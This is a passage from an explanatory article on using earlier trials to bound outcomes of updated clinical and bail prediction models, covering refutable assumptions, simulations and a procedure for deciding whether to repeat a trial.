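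If the patient really had bronchitis, B would instead give the lower limit and A the upper limit. Doctors would be less likely to follow the new model's wrong advice than to follow B's, so patients should do at least as well as they did with B. They should do no better than they did with A, because A's advice was right.

In the blood-clot example, suppose 30 of the 40 new alerts are right. In the control arm, 14 of 30 similar patients with clots recovered, as did 8 of 10 similar patients without clots. With the new alerts, at least 14 of the 30 patients with clots should recover, and at most 8 of the 10 without, so the total number of recoveries among the 40 is between 14 and 38 instead of between 0 and 40.

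But allowing for harm from false alerts can also lower the bottom of the range. Suppose 50 of the 200 alerts that both versions give are false, and 40 of the 50 patients with false alerts recovered with the old version. If doctors trust the new version more, fewer of these patients might recover, and the hospital can't tell how many fewer because it has not tested a more accurate model. The range for all 1,000 patients becomes 0.749 to 0.873, compared with 0.775 to 0.885 under Chen and Oberst's assumptions.

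A trial of at least two models can refute each of these assumptions.

| Assumption | Cases to compare | Result that refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| **A right prediction does no harm** | One model was right and the other wrong | People did better with the wrong prediction |
| **Trust helps when the model is right** | Both models made the same right prediction | People did worse with the better-performing model |
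| **Trust hurts when the model is wrong** | Both models made the same wrong prediction | People did better with the better-performing model |
| **A neutral recommendation has the same effect from any model** | Both models were neutral | Outcomes differed |

Any such difference must be too large to attribute to chance. Passing these tests doesn't prove the assumptions, because an average can hide harm to some people, and a future model may affect people differently. If a test refutes one assumption, researchers can drop that assumption and accept a wider range.

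### Simulated judges with a new alert

Zhang and colleagues tried their method in simulations based on the files and risk scores of 1,891 arrestees in Dane County. An alert made the simulated judges more likely to require bail, especially if the algorithm was precise. The outcome was a score from 0 to 1, which was higher if the arrestee turned up in court and slightly lower if the judge required bail.

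| Earlier data | New rule | Share with an alert | Width of Chen and Oberst's range | Width of Zhang and colleagues' range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trial of alerts for scores above 3** | Alert above 1 | 80% | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| **Trial of alerts for scores above 3** | Alert based on a new score | 46% | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| **Decisions without alerts** | Alert above 3 | 28% | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| **Decisions without alerts** | Alert above 1 | 80% | 0.80 | 0.45 |

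In the last two rows, the width of Chen and Oberst's range equals the share of arrestees with an alert. No judge in the earlier data had seen an alert, so the method allows any outcome after an alert. Knowing which alerts were right cut the width by 43% to 67% across the four simulations, and every range contained the true value.

The ranges were still too wide to choose between the rules. The true values were all between 0.69 and 0.73, while even the narrowest range was 0.12 wide. Zhang and colleagues also built the simulated judges to trust precise algorithms more, so the results do not show that real judges would do the same.

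The simulations also assumed we know whether each arrestee would miss court if released without bail. In a fifth simulation, Zhang and colleagues hid this outcome for everyone who had to pay bail. The range in the third row widened from 0.14 to 0.20 and still contained the true value, even though the missing outcomes violated the method's assumptions. In other data, the range might not contain the true value.

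### Where the old trial stops being a guide

Missing answers are a serious problem in bail cases because the judge's decision determines which answers are missing. Zhang and colleagues show that their method still works if the chance of a missing answer depends only on recorded characteristics and some answers are available for every kind of case. The first condition fails when a judge requires bail because of something said in court.

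The method also fails if a prediction changes the outcome it predicts, as when an alert about approaching sepsis prompts a doctor to prevent it. The method suits diagnosis better, because an alert can't change whether a patient already has a blood clot.

Both methods assume that a model affects people only through its recommendations and its performance. But a louder alarm or a new explanation could change doctors' decisions even if the recommendations and performance stayed the same. People may also respond differently as they get used to the tool.

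Doctors also need time to discover how well a new version performs. Bansal and colleagues describe a doctor who has learned to trust a 95% accurate model's predictions about which elderly patients will return to hospital. The developer replaces it with a 98% accurate model that makes mistakes on elderly patients. Until the doctor notices, he or she will trust the new model too much for these patients, who could do worse than the calculated lower limit.

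Applying an old trial is even harder with free-text systems, because two versions of a language model rarely write the same answer. Researchers could sort answers into categories such as "go to hospital" and "stay at home", but they would have to assume that wording within a category makes no difference. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, people often left out relevant conditions that the chatbot had mentioned, so how an answer presents its advice may matter a great deal. It can also be unclear which version is in use. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) notes that providers release new models, organisations adjust prompts, and the documents a system draws on change over time.

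### Deciding whether to repeat the trial

A hospital considering an update could proceed as follows:

1. Before looking at any results, decide whether the new version must beat having no algorithm or must at least match the old version, and choose the smallest acceptable success rate.
2. List everything else that has changed since the trial, including the patients, the available treatments and the way the software displays its advice. If a change could alter how doctors respond, or what happens to patients afterwards, the old results are not enough.
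3. Run the new version on the old trial's cases and silently on current ones. Count the disagreements and look for new mistakes. When Bansal and colleagues retrained a model of reoffending on more data, its AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.72, but the new version was wrong in 28% of the cases the old one had got right.
4. Calculate the range of possible success rates, using only assumptions that seem plausible and that the old trial has not refuted. Widen it to allow for sampling error.
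5. Adopt the update if the whole range is acceptable, and reject it if none of it is. If only part of the range is acceptable, run a new trial. That trial can recruit mainly patients on whom the versions disagree, but only if doctors respond in the same way to recommendations that both versions make.

In the blood-clot example, suppose 76% of patients recovered without alerts and 80% with the old version. Under Chen and Oberst's assumptions, between 77.5% and 88.5% would recover with the more accurate new version. It would be better than no algorithm, but the hospital couldn't tell whether it was better than the old version. If false alerts can do harm, the lower limit is 74.9%, and the new version might be worse than no algorithm.

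The gap between 76% and 77.5% could also easily be due to chance, because with 1,000 patients in each arm it is less than one standard error. This hospital should keep the old version while it tests the new one.

An organisation that expects frequent updates can plan for them from the start. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a review of trial designs, describes adaptive platform trials, which add new versions as extra arms and drop old ones under rules set in advance. For language models, where a full trial may not be feasible, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* suggests silent running followed by a limited rollout, with careful monitoring and stopping criteria agreed beforehand.
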